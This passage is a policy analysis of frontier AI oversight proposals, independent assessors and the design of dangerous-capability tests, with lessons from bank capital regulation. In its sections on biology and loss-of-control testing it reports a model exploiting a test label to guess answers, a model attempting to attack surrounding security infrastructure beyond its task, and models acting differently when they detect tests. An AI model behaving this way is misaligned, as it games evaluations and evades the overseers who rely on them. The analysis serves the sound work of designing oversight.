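The proposal is much more precise about what happens after the assessment. The IVO would report at least every six months to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't withhold a bad report from the government. The developer would have 14 days to explain how it would fix any problems, and the IVO would give its opinion on the plan within another week. If the IVO found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use.

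A bad report has less force if the danger isn't imminent. The bill sets fines of up to $1 million a day for developers that don't hire an IVO, refuse it access or mislead the government about its findings, but it doesn't list a fine for failing the assessment or rejecting the recommended fixes. The Under Secretary would have to specify by rule when corrective action is mandatory, and much of a bad report's effect would depend on those rules.

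### The earlier draft and the later revision

The July bill grew out of Trahan and Obernolte's June discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Under that draft, CAISI would have licensed the IVOs, and one IVO would have done both jobs that the bill separates, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office.

| | Great American AI Act draft | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 |
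|---|---|---|
| Who licenses IVOs | CAISI | New Under Secretary for AI Security |
| Who must hire one | Developers with more than $500 million in revenue | Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years |
| Who checks that a developer follows its framework | The IVO | An auditor that needs no license |
| Who judges whether the framework is adequate | The IVO | The IVO |
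| Effect on state laws | Overrides laws aimed at AI model development for three years | Bars new state duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting |

Splitting the two jobs has some merit. Checking whether a company did what it promised is ordinary audit work, and many more firms can do it than can judge a test of biological risk. But the July bill also raised the revenue threshold for hiring an IVO, so fewer developers would have faced the harder assessment.

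In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good as written because it overrode so many state laws. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026) was also lukewarm about the July version.

Trahan has since revised the bill. Hashim and colleagues report that the new version keeps the IVOs and the power to block dangerous models but no longer preempts stronger state laws. Obernolte, who co-led the July bill, is not formally on the new one, though Trahan says they are still talking. Dropping preemption reduces the harm if Congress designs the assessor system badly. If IVOs turned out to be lenient, Illinois could keep its own audits or make them stricter, which the July bill would have prevented.

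### Outside assessors already at work

Europe has external evaluators but does not license them. The EU's code directs developers to use independent outside evaluators, and the AI Office has begun to work out who qualifies. On July 15, 2026, it presented experts from 19 organizations with a proposal to score evaluators on qualification and independence, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. Qualified evaluators know the relevant field and how to test for systemic risks, and independent ones are free from the developer's managerial, financial or operational influence.

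The participants broadly welcomed the proposal, but they raised concerns and suggested clarifications to the scoring system and its criteria for financial and managerial independence. Those criteria are hard to define when developers pay for most of the work. It is unclear, for example, whether an evaluator that gets 40% of its income from one developer is half as independent as one that gets 20%. A score at least lets officials give such an evaluator's results less weight without discarding them, whereas a license can only be granted or refused. The AI Office describes the criteria as its current views and says they may change.

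The European AI Office is also planning a workshop on embedded evaluations, in which outside assessors work inside a developer. Anthropic and OpenAI have both started this voluntarily. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic said it had given six METR staff access much like its own employees', and compared them to examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published in November, names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

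This kind of access can produce findings that the company hadn't published. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR used internal data to estimate that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR also concluded that the company's August risk report had understated the acceleration. An evaluator with only public access probably couldn't have established either point. But everyone else has to trust METR's reading of the evidence it found most informative, because Anthropic redacted most of it in case it helped other developers speed up too.

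Licensing would change the conditions assessors work under more than it would change who does the work. At present, each company picks its assessors and agrees with them on what to examine. Under the FRONTIER Act, an IVO would have a legal right to the records, staff and systems it needed, and its report would have to describe any serious limits on its access. But the pool of qualified assessors is small. METR already works with both companies, and a regulator hoping for several competing IVOs might find that many of the qualified people work for the same few organizations.

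The White House's deadline of December 31, 2026 for hiring external safety auditors applies whether or not auditors have been licensed or scored. OpenAI and Anthropic can presumably name the assessors they already have. A developer without one has less than a month to find an auditor, agree on access and sign a contract. Nobody has yet said which auditors are good enough, and the easiest to hire in that time will be one that asks for little access.

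### Will assessors compete on leniency?

A company that has to buy an assessment usually wants one that is cheap, quick and favorable. An IVO with about five large customers might get a third of its income from a single developer. It could keep that customer without lying, by choosing the lower of two plausible probabilities or the broader count of benefits, and the bill's test is loose enough to allow both.

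In a collection of supporters' statements that Capitol Releases reproduced, Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, describes the verifiers in such a market as "accountable for real-world outcomes". The bill tries to provide for that by letting the Under Secretary revoke the license of an IVO whose verified models have inadequate safeguards, even if no catastrophe has happened. The Under Secretary can also order an extra assessment to reproduce an earlier finding, which gives officials a way to catch a lenient assessor in time.

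However, officials might find it hard to revoke a license. If there were only three IVOs, removing one could leave two large developers without an assessor, so officials would hesitate. Licensing also works better against bad methods than against generous judgments. An IVO could follow an approved plan exactly and still be optimistic in every estimate.

The conflict-of-interest rules would make IVOs report their funding and check their own staff and leaders for ties to the industry. The bill bars a developer from making the annual auditor's pay depend on the result, and bars either from having a financial interest in the other, but it leaves such details for IVOs to the Under Secretary. Even under strict rules, the developer would still choose the IVO, pay it and presumably be able to replace it when the contract ends. Fixing the length of the engagement, say at five years, would help more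 than adding disclosure requirements.

The Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programs for Congress, would report every year on whether IVOs were independent and whether there were enough of them. It would have no power over any license or assessment. Its first report would be due a year after the bill became law, quite possibly before any developer had to have an IVO. In that case, the report could describe the applicants but not how leniently they assessed developers.

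The bill also makes leniency safer for IVOs. An IVO would be immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe caused by a model it had assessed, unless the case involved death or serious injury and the plaintiff proved willful misconduct, not just carelessness, by clear and convincing evidence. Few firms would enter the market without protection, because one successful claim after a disaster could bankrupt any assessor. But capping liability, perhaps at a few times the IVO's annual fees, would keep some of the pressure to be careful.

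Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, calls the bill a meaningful step forward but argues that oversight begins too late without truly independent verification and records made at the time. Such records matter a lot for AI tests because an assessor who arrives months later can't easily tell how hard a developer tried to draw out a model's abilities unless someone logged the prompts, tools and number of attempts.

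Pollution audits in India provide better evidence about who should pay assessors. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues describe an experiment in Gujarat, where factories had been choosing and paying their own auditors. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them fixed fees from a central pool and had other auditors repeat some of their measurements. The randomly assigned auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution standard, and the factories they audited then polluted less.

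The Gujarat experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show which mattered most. Chimney smoke is also much easier to remeasure than the benefits of a model. Still, of the measures used in Gujarat, the FRONTIER Act provides only for the repeat checks, and Congress could add the rest fairly easily. Developers would pay a fee to the Under Secretary, who would assign each developer an IVO and pay the IVO. The bill already charges large developers fees to cover the cost of registering them. IVOs would then compete to impress the regulator. This would give up some of the market that Hadfield and Clark wanted but keep the reward for better methods.

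### Government assessors for five developers

Once the government chooses the assessors, pays them and approves their methods, it could reasonably do the assessments itself. The Institute for Security and Technology raised this option for the same group of about five frontier labs. The July bill's revenue threshold makes the option more attractive because it limits the hardest assessments to very large companies.

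The government would need many of the same experts even if it licensed private assessors. An Under Secretary who must decide whether every element of an IVO's plan is adequate needs people who understand tests for biological, cyberattack and loss-of-control risks. If such people are scarce, a licensing system spreads them across the regulator and several private firms, while developers try to hire them too.

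Money is a smaller obstacle than it seems. The Great American AI Act draft would have authorized $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029 and let it pay technical experts above the usual federal pay scale. METR reported that the laboratory trial of novices cost $1.9 million. At that price, two such trials a year for each of five developers would cost $19 million, about a fifth of CAISI's proposed annual funding.

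The best argument for private assessors is probably political. The federal reviews since June have shown that an administration can hold back a model without publishing its criteria. An IVO's report would go to both the developer and the government, and the developer would have to publish a redacted copy within 30 days. If an official then blocked a model that the IVO had approved, or ignored a warning about a favored company, outsiders could compare the decision with the report. A government assessor could publish reports on the same terms, but it would work for the officials its reports might embarrass.

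Congress could also begin with government assessments and license private firms later, if there were too many covered developers for government staff to assess. Under the July bill, developers would not have to hire an IVO until the Under Secretary had licensed one with room for a new client, and they would then have up to a year to comply. Until then, no one would be responsible for regularly judging whether a large developer's safeguards were adequate.

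## Whether a regulator can write sound tests and keep them current

A government assessor, a licensed firm and the AI Office would all need tests that measure the intended danger, and new tests when models become too capable for the old ones. People who want developers to choose their own methods doubt that a regulator can write sound tests or keep them current. Their case is stronger for some risks than for others.

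Government institutes have begun to agree on methods, but so far only for the simplest tests. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the US, the UK, Japan and the European Union, gives its first agreed guidance in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The guidance covers tests that software can mark, such as multiple-choice questions. It leaves out tests of agents (models that use tools and work through a task on their own), attempts to break safeguards, studies of how much a model helps people, and tests of what a model tends to do. It also doesn't cover how to build a test or interpret the result. A regulator writing rules on weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control would need guidance on most of these omitted subjects.

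Some of it may take a while. The network's members tested agents together in 2025, but in July 2026 they were still planning their guidance on the subject, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). (AISI is the UK's AI Security Institute, which coordinates the network.)

CAISI and NIST, the standards agency that houses it, released two drafts on AI testing in 2026, but neither gives a regulator a test to prescribe. In January CAISI asked for comments on draft voluntary guidelines for automated tests. The announcement, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, describes consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge". In August NIST published a draft that helps organizations build their own evaluations instead of relying on one-size-fits-all tests, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI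 Evaluation Framework* (2026).

### Cyberattacks and biology

A big advantage of cyber tests is that a computer can check whether an attack worked. Typically the tester hides a string of text, called a flag, on a target machine, and the model passes if it retrieves the flag. ExploitGym, one of the tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), has 869 challenges of this kind, all based on known software flaws.

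Even these tests can go wrong. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how nine members of the network tested agents together. For the cyber part, testers gave two unnamed models hacking challenges from two public collections, Intercode and Cybench. An automated scan of the Intercode records flagged internet access failures in almost all of about 40 hard tasks. About half of all runs also hit a file problem, such as a missing or unreadable file. So some of the low scores may have come from faults in the test setup.

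Test scores can also overstate a model's ability. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which uses 41 known flaws in a browser component, but OpenAI thinks the result may be inflated. In one task, the model failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then succeeded by using a different published flaw that it recalled. OpenAI therefore built a second version from flaws published after the model's knowledge cutoff.

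A regulator could require a test built from flaws disclosed after a model's training cutoff, without listing those flaws in the rule. Each new model would then get a fresh test without anyone amending the law, but someone would have to build each test and check that it worked.

Biology testers have a fairly well-established way to measure knowledge, in which some experts write questions and others answer them to give a baseline. OpenAI uses four such tests to judge whether a model could help a novice make a known biological weapon. Astra passed OpenAI's threshold on three of them, and OpenAI is thinking of retiring two of those because they may now be too easy to distinguish between strong models. On the fourth, which covers fixing errors in published laboratory protocols, Astra scored 45% under OpenAI's most generous scoring, below the 54% threshold. A regulator that had prescribed only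 this test would have reached the opposite conclusion about the model.

Tests for novel weapons are much less settled. OpenAI used to have three and is replacing two of them. In one of those two, early versions of the model worked out that each question had a single right answer, because a label in the test environment included the phrase "single_true". The three new tests use unpublished experimental data, which makes them harder to cheat on. But OpenAI says setting thresholds for them is difficult, and it relied on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. In one test, the model has to predict how a virus that infects bacteria will evolve, which OpenAI accepts is not directly relevant to a threat. These choices are reasonable for a company trying out a method, but they would be a weak basis for a legal pass mark.

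### Loss of control and automated AI research

The Institute for Security and Technology says there is no accepted way to measure loss of control or recursive self-improvement, and that even cyber and weapons capabilities lack agreed evaluation methods. That is fair about thresholds and elicitation but slightly overstated for cyber tests, where a computer can at least check whether the attack worked.

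Experts don't always agree on which result of a loss-of-control test is the good one. OpenAI gave its models very hard hacking tasks and checked whether they tried to attack surrounding security infrastructure outside the assignment. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to in 56% of tests that simulated the benchmark environment, and Astra never did. OpenAI counts this as evidence of better alignment. *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on the system card, treats it as a warning and argues that a moderate fall would have been more reassuring than a fall to zero. Models can behave differently when they detect a test. A regulator can't sensibly set a pass mark while informed people disagree about whether a lower number is better.

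The tests are also still changing. OpenAI published the Astra system card on September 3, 2026, and had updated some of its alignment evaluations by September 22.

OpenAI's main evidence on AI-driven AI research includes a test of 41 real bugs from its own experiments, each of which had taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix. Astra fixed 78% of them, which OpenAI says is below its threshold for concern. According to the commentary, readers can't tell from this part of the system card what score would require a response. Another developer couldn't easily run the same test, because it uses OpenAI's internal research. In a second test, models have to write code for OpenAI's own hardware.

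METR's work at Anthropic instead measured how fast the company's models were improving. The two measures could easily give different results. A model might fix nearly every bug while a shortage of computing power held the research back, or miss many bugs and still speed up everything else. A regulator that prescribed either measure would be deciding what counts as dangerous automation, which researchers haven't yet agreed on.

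### How the tester's choices change the result

Suppose a model has a 10% chance of completing a hacking task on any one attempt, and that each attempt is independent. The chance that it fails ten times in a row is 0.9^10, or about 35%. So the chance that it succeeds at least once in ten attempts is

1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 65%.

If the law restricts models that complete the task at least 50% of the time, this model is far below the threshold with one attempt, crosses it at the seventh, and is well above it with ten. A 50% threshold over ten attempts is the same as a threshold of about 6.7% on a single attempt, so a rule needs to give the number of attempts as well as the percentage to set a threshold.

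The number of attempts a test should allow depends on the attacker. Someone searching for a flaw in a copy of a program on their own computer can try thousands of times unnoticed, while someone attacking a bank's live network may be locked out after the first mistake. The regulator therefore has to decide which threat scenario to test before it can choose the scoring rule.

Real attempts are not fully independent. A model that always solves one task in ten and never solves the other nine also averages 10%, and letting it try ten times makes no difference. The joint exercise suggests that real models fall between this case and full independence. Over repeated attempts at 79 Intercode tasks, one model sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed on 57% of them, and the other did so on 49%. Allowing ten attempts instead of one would have changed both models' scores a great deal. OpenAI uses different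 counts within one system card, crediting the best results across five attempts on ExploitBench and reporting the best of four on another cyber test.

The wording of the prompt also affects scores. Seah and colleagues told two models to reason step by step, and one version of the prompt included a worked example. One model's average on Intercode fell from 67.5% to about 62%, and the other's fell from 56.5% to as low as 50.8%. Many people would have called this prompting good practice, and a rule-writer might have required it.

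Limits on how long a model may work raise a similar problem. Testers usually set these limits in tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. In the joint exercise, the two models gained very little from limits above one million tokens, so a regulator could reasonably have written a one-million-token limit into its test. That limit would have become too low. AISI has a simulated attack on a computer network, called The Last Ones, that would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model it tested could complete the attack with fewer than 30 million tokens. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, another AISI study, compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 and found that results kept improving as the models used more computing power. With the one-million-token limit, every model would have failed The Last Ones, and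 officials might have concluded that none could complete it.

Some choices concern answers the model never gave. One of OpenAI's biology tests has 60 multiple-choice questions about practical know-how that rarely gets written down. Astra scored 63.3%, or 38 questions, but it declined to answer many of the others because OpenAI had trained it to refuse dangerous requests. OpenAI then counted the refusals as successes, which raised the score to 90%, or 54 questions. The gap between the two scores is 16 questions, and the verdict depends on what the tester assumes about them:

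| Treatment of the 16 refused questions | Score | Result against the 80% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as wrong | 63.3% | Below |
| Assume the model would have guessed, with four options each | 70% | Below |
| Leave them out | 86.4% | Above |
| Count them as right | 90% | Above |

The first and last rows are OpenAI's figures and the middle two follow from them. SecureBio, which also tested Astra, leaves refusals out.

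OpenAI's choice to count refusals as correct answers is the cautious option, since it gives an upper bound on what the model knows and leads to more safeguards. But it makes the scores a poor way to compare models, because a model that refused every question would score 100%. OpenAI attributes most of the large jumps in its reported biology scores to safety training that made Astra refuse more often.

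OpenAI has versions of its models that don't refuse, and it used them for its tests on novel weapons. Running the 60 questions on such a version would have been better than arguing over the table, because it would have removed most of the guesswork. The EU's code already requires something like this when the attacker in the scenario could remove the refusals.

A regulator also has to decide whether to compare models or find out the most each one can do. NAAIMES recommends scoring every model's answers the same way, but accepts that a prompt that suits one model may not suit another. Identical prompts allow a fair comparison but can badly underestimate a model that needs different ones. The simplest solution is to require two runs, one with standard settings and one in which the developer tries to get the best results it can from the model.

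### Money and staff

CAISI's appropriation is $15 million, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* on the Great American AI Act draft. The draft proposed $100 million a year. The difference matters most for tests that involve people, because at the price METR reported, ten laboratory trials with novices would cost more than CAISI's current budget.

Tests that run on computers are much cheaper. Assuming a million tokens cost $10, ten attempts at a task, each using 30 million tokens, would cost $3,000. A hundred such tasks would cost $300,000 per model. The Institute for Security and Technology likewise expects computing to be a smaller problem than setting up computers cleared for classified work or hiring experts whom AI companies also want.

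The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have given a new Under Secretary many of the duties that the earlier draft gave CAISI, but it dropped the $100 million and the special pay powers. Dropping them looks like a mistake, because the new office would have had to recruit people, write its first rules and start licensing assessors all at once.

Europe's AI Office is short of people too, but it has experience of testing. It was one of three members that ran the cyber tests in the joint exercise, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). That counts against the idea that only developers can do this work.

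Keeping tests current is harder than writing them. The longest task in AISI's main set of narrow cyber challenges would take a human expert 12 hours. By May 2026, two models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, were succeeding nearly every time on the longest tasks, even with a tight token limit, so the set could no longer measure the limits of their abilities. AISI can respond by building longer tasks, but a regulator whose test is part of a binding rule may first have to change the rule.

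### How fast a rule can change

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete reliably was doubling every eight months. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that AISI later cut this doubling time roughly in half, and that the newest models were ahead of even the faster trend. If the length doubles every four months, models can reliably complete tasks almost three times longer after 180 days and about 23 times longer after 18 months.

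The FRONTIER Act sets a 180-day deadline for its main rules. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* explains why that would be quick for a US agency. The agency normally has to publish a proposed rule, take public comments, respond to them and publish a final version. It then has to wait at least 30 to 60 days before the rule takes effect. Getting from proposal to final rule takes several months to several years. If the rule is economically significant, a White House office also reviews it, which typically adds several months. Changing a binding rule means going through most of this again.

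Congress passed a law in 2022 requiring companies to report cyber incidents, but four years later the government still had not settled which incidents they must report, according to the Institute for Security and Technology. A duty to test for "loss of control" could easily stall in the same way.

Agencies can sometimes go faster by skipping steps for "good cause", as the Commerce Department did in October 2023 when it waived the usual 30-day wait to tighten export controls on AI chips. Congress can also set deadlines or shorten the comment period. Congress would also be wise to give the agency explicit power to name and replace tests. Since the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright*, courts no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an unclear law, so a developer would have a better chance of overturning a new test if Congress had only implied that the agency could issue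 it.

A regulator that adopted a test without public comment would lose some of the checking that outsiders provide. For example, when OpenAI used a public cyber test called SEC-bench Pro, it found that the marking software could not reliably determine whether a model had found the intended flaw. OpenAI fixed its own version and told the test's maintainers. A short comment period, perhaps 30 days for replacing a test already in the rules, would keep most of that checking.

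The EU code is easier to change, at least formally. The AI Act requires the AI Office to encourage and facilitate reviews of the code as appropriate, particularly as new standards emerge, and the US procedure doesn't apply. But the first version took nine months to draft, and because signing is voluntary, a company that disliked a stricter version could presumably leave. Much of the updating happens without a redraft, since the code requires state-of-the-art methods and the Commission can publish guidance on what that means. The Commission can also amend the Act's computing threshold, and the benchmarks it uses to decide which models pose systemic risk, without a new law.

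Europe imposes a duty on developers that can keep up with the science but leaves them unsure what it requires. A US rule naming a test would be clear at first but might be out of date within a year.

### How a legal proxy goes stale

Legislators often regulate an easily measured proxy because the thing they care about is hard to measure. They use computing power as a proxy for an AI model's capabilities, and capabilities as a proxy for risk. A proxy works as long as it rises and falls with what it represents, but changes in technology can end that correlation while the wording of the law stays the same.

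*The Governance Misspecification Problem* describes how US export controls on supercomputers became outdated. The controls were meant to stop other countries from using supercomputers to design missiles and nuclear weapons. In 1991 they covered any computer that could perform more than 195 million theoretical operations per second. Ordinary computers soon reached that speed. The government raised the limit repeatedly, three times in 2000 alone, until it was more than 400 times the original.

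Those changes came quickly enough, but the policy failed anyway. By the late 1990s people could outperform most supercomputers by linking many ordinary computers together, so no limit on a single machine would have worked. The government still kept the same measure until 2006.

The Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 failed in a similar way and was obsolete less than six years after it passed. Congress expected people to copy music onto digital tape, and charged royalties on devices that made digital copies. But the law's definition of a digital music recording excluded anything stored on a computer's hard drive. A federal appeals court held that the law did not cover an early MP3 player, because the player took its music from a computer.

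A regulator can update an outdated threshold fairly easily if the law allows it, but it has much more trouble when a test measures the wrong thing. For example, it could raise the pass mark on the Virology Capabilities Test, which consists of written questions, but that won't help if the danger comes from agents that work for days with laboratory software. Officials may not notice the problem until after an incident, especially if developers have meanwhile learned to train for the test.

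*The Governance Misspecification Problem* recommends stating a rule's purpose in its text and regularly reviewing whether the rule still serves it, but reports that agencies often treat such reviews as box-checking. An expiry date would be harder to ignore. Each prescribed test could lapse after a year unless the regulator showed that the test still separated dangerous models from safer ones. A stricter requirement, such as individual approval by the regulator, would have to apply when a test lapsed. Otherwise, developers would benefit whenever the regulator was late.

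### Prescribing rigor first

Schuett and colleagues' combination of specific reporting duties and flexible testing duties fits most of this evidence. The Institute for Security and Technology also says transparency is the part of OpenAI's blueprint that a government could set up soonest, because it could build on companies' reports and the California and EU requirements.

But a regulator can go further than reporting without choosing a test. It could set minimum standards for how developers run whatever tests they choose, and require them to:

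- report the success rate on one attempt and over ten
- test a version of the model that doesn't refuse, or show the score with refusals counted as right and as wrong
- raise the token budget until the score stops improving or the cost exceeds what the attacker in the scenario could afford
- adjust prompts on one set of questions and report results on another
- keep complete records of every run, and have people read a sample of the failures.

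NAAIMES already recommends the last two in some form. As a starting point, it suggests using 70–80% of the questions to adjust prompts and keeping the rest for the final result. None of these requirements contains a number that is likely to become outdated as models improve. They would also have caught most of the problems described above, including the broken files, which someone reading the records would have noticed. They make testing more expensive, since ten attempts cost about ten times as much as one, but the added expense is small for companies of this size.

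A regulator could later prescribe fixed tests where the methods are good enough. A sensible rule would be to prescribe a test only when separate teams get similar results on the same model, the best models still score well below full marks, and experts broadly agree on what a high score means. Cyber challenges built from newly disclosed flaws probably come closest to meeting this standard. Virology questions no longer qualify because the leading models score too high on them, and no test for loss of control comes close. NAAIMES or a similar network could find out which tests qualify by having several institutes run each one separately, which would cost much less than a court case over a bad rule.

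Supporters of government-set tests seriously object to this because the firmest rules would apply to the risks people understand best, while developers would keep the most freedom on loss of control, the risk for which the incidents of 2026 most alarmed Congress. A disaster could happen before the science is ready.

A regulator can require safeguards before it has a sound test. OpenAI treated Astra as highly capable in biology as a precaution, while accepting that laboratory studies might later show otherwise. A law could apply the same default to loss of control, requiring a developer to assume its most advanced models might escape or attack other systems until the regulator accepted evidence to the contrary. With no agreed test, a developer might be unable to provide that evidence for years, even for a harmless model. The default is therefore much easier to justify for measures such as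 isolating test environments and monitoring what agents do than for a ban on release.

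## What banks, cars and aircraft show about who sets the test

Supporters of government-set tests expect companies to choose tests that make their products look good. The evidence from AI is thin and mixed. METR found that Anthropic's risk report understated how fast the company's models were improving, but OpenAI scored refusals in a way that made its own model look more dangerous. Writers on AI regulation therefore often turn to older industries, where people can compare what companies reported with what happened later.

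*AI-relevant regulatory precedents* (Anderson-Samways, Delaney and colleagues, 2024) scored US federal agencies on measures such as expertise, use of risk assessment and fines against powerful companies, to find useful comparisons. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) came first, and the Federal Reserve, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) were all in the top 5%. A high score means an agency is worth studying, not that its methods worked. For example, Volkswagen deceived the EPA, and the FAA approved the Boeing 737 MAX.

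These industries give reasons to distrust both tests that companies influence and tests that governments write. Banks and Boeing had a lot of influence over how regulators judged them, and the results were worse for it. Carmakers had to take a test that governments had written, and they learned to pass it without making their cars much cleaner on the road.

### Banks that use their own risk models

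Banks must fund part of their lending with capital, which is mostly shareholders' money and absorbs losses when loans go bad. The riskier the loans, the more capital a bank needs. Under the first international agreement, Basel I (1988), regulators sorted assets into a few groups and gave each group a fixed risk weight. If capital has to equal 10% of risk-weighted assets, a €100 million loan needs €10 million of capital at a 100% weight and €5 million at a 50% weight. The fixed weights gave banks a reason to pick the riskiest assets in each group, because those paid more and needed no extra capital.

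Basel II, which Germany introduced in 2007, let banks estimate the risk of each loan with their own models. The most important estimate is the probability that a borrower will default within a year, and a lower estimate means the bank has to hold less capital. A bank had to show that it had used a model internally for at least three years, get approval from German supervisors and check the model against actual defaults every year. SB 53 is much looser, because no official approves a developer's methods.

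*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) tested how accurate these estimates were once capital depended on them. It used central bank records of loans of at least €1.5 million from 1,603 German banks. Only 45 banks, mostly very large ones, chose to use their own models, but those banks made about half of the loans. Supervisors approved the models one loan portfolio at a time over several years, which created a natural experiment. For example, two of these banks might lend to the same engineering company when one has already moved its loan to the new system and the other is still waiting for approval. Both have to estimate the company's chance of default over the next year, but only the first bank saves capital if its estimate is low.

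For the same company in the same year, estimates were 22 to 29% lower when they affected capital. For a typical borrower, that reduced the capital requirement by 12.5 to 17.5%. Losses on these loans were similar or higher, and so were the interest rates, which suggests the banks knew about the risk when they priced the loans. Behn and colleagues calculate that using actual default rates would have raised the required capital by €34.7 billion, or 76%.

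The underestimates were largest where banks had the most to gain, such as at banks short of capital. They were also larger under rules that let banks estimate more of the inputs. But Behn and colleagues do not allege fraud. Banks' estimates barely changed when existing loans moved to the new system, and the underestimation was worse in loans made after the reform. Behn and colleagues compare this to Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to aim for it. Something similar could happen in AI testing without anyone lying. A team has to choose prompts, the number of attempts and a scoring rule, and it may look harder for mistakes in a result that would delay a release.

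Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, found a similar pattern in the United States. They studied 14,870 syndicated loans, which several banks share, using quarterly reports from 15 banks between 2010 and 2013. For each loan, they compared a bank's estimate of default risk with the median estimate from the reporting banks. Banks with less capital reported lower risk, even after the study controlled for lasting differences between banks, such as some always being more optimistic. The effect was stronger for privately held borrowers, because outsiders know less about them and banks therefore have more discretion.

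The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. The 2014 version of *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models* reports that the bias could change the risk-weighted value of a typical loan by 33%, while an undated set of slides with the same title gives a reduction of up to 20%.

Another way to check banks' models is to have all the banks assess the same loans. The Basel Committee, a group of bank supervisors that writes the international rules, did this with 32 large banks from 13 jurisdictions and published the results in *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP)* (2013). The borrowers were governments, banks and large companies, most of which rarely default. The banks largely agreed on which borrowers were riskier, but not on how risky they were. If every bank had reported a capital ratio of 10%, switching to the median bank's risk weights would have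 changed the ratio by no more than one percentage point at 22 of the 32 banks. At a few outliers, it would have risen or fallen by as much as two points.

This exercise measured how much the banks disagreed, not whether they were biased. The Committee thought that up to three quarters of the variation in banks' risk weights for credit reflected real differences in what they owned. Still, the banks disagreed most about the risk of lending to governments, and the Committee suggested that this was partly because they had too little data on defaults. Developers have even less data on catastrophes caused by AI. They might agree that one model is more dangerous than another and still disagree about whether either is too dangerous to release.

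The Basel Committee responded by limiting banks' models but not abolishing them. In *Finalising Basel III* (2017), it accepted that banks have an incentive to minimize risk weights. Under its rules, a bank's own models can't reduce its total risk-weighted assets below 72.5% of what the standard formula gives. If the formula gives €100 billion, the bank has to count at least €72.5 billion. The Committee also set minimum values for some model inputs, including the probability of default. It banned banks' own models entirely for shares and for operational risk, which includes fraud and failed computer systems.

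These corrections have been slow. The Committee planned to phase in the floor from 2022 to 2027, but US regulators were still rewriting their version in March 2026, when they withdrew a 2023 proposal, according to the R Street Institute's *Basel Capital Proposals Are Getting a Much-Needed Update* (2026). Forvis Mazars' *Basel III* describes the new US plan as a single approach that replaces two parallel ones, though banks may still use their own models for some market risks.

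The banking studies are probably the best evidence that incentives distort companies' risk estimates, and bank supervisors have far more access than AI regulators do. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) reports that US agencies employed over 60,000 bank examiners in May 2022 and that regulators see hundreds, if not thousands, of indicators for each bank every quarter. If biased estimates can get past bank supervisors, they could easily get past the 40 people who worked on safety at Europe's AI Office in June.

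Banks make thousands of loans, and enough borrowers default for researchers to check the banks' risk estimates. A few dozen model releases are too few to check an estimate of a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe, so a bias as large as the banks' might never be discovered. But a frontier developer makes only a few big release decisions a year, and journalists, rivals and researchers examine each one. The developer may therefore have less freedom to bias its estimates than a bank officer entering a number for one of many loans.

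A regulator could copy both of the Basel Committee's methods. It could give each of the roughly five frontier developers the same open-weight model and ask whether it crosses the thresholds in their frameworks. If two say yes and three say no, the regulator learns how much a verdict depends on who wrote the framework. It could also use a standard test as a floor. For example, a developer with reassuring results from its own tests might be allowed safeguards at most one level weaker than the standard test implies. The floor would need a standard test that still works, so cyberattacks would be a better place to start than loss of control.

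### A stress test that banks can study in advance

The Federal Reserve also runs its own stress test, using its own models to estimate how much capital each large bank would lose in a hypothetical severe recession or market crash. The Federal Reserve (2025) proposed disclosing these models and taking public comments on them. Campbell (2026) reports in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* that the Board voted 6–1 on September 30, 2026 to finalize the changes. The Federal Reserve will now seek comments on the models and scenarios every year and average each bank's results over two years.

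Michael Barr, a Fed governor, had opposed the proposal. In *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, Barr (2025) predicts that banks will move into assets whose risks the published models underestimate, and make their balance sheets look safer at test time. He expects banks to object to the parts of the models that raise their capital requirements and keep quiet about the parts that are too lenient, so each round of comments will tend to weaken the test. Banks may also neglect their own risk management and copy the Fed's models, and the whole system would then miss the same risks. Barr adds that the Fed can't take back a model's details once it has published them.

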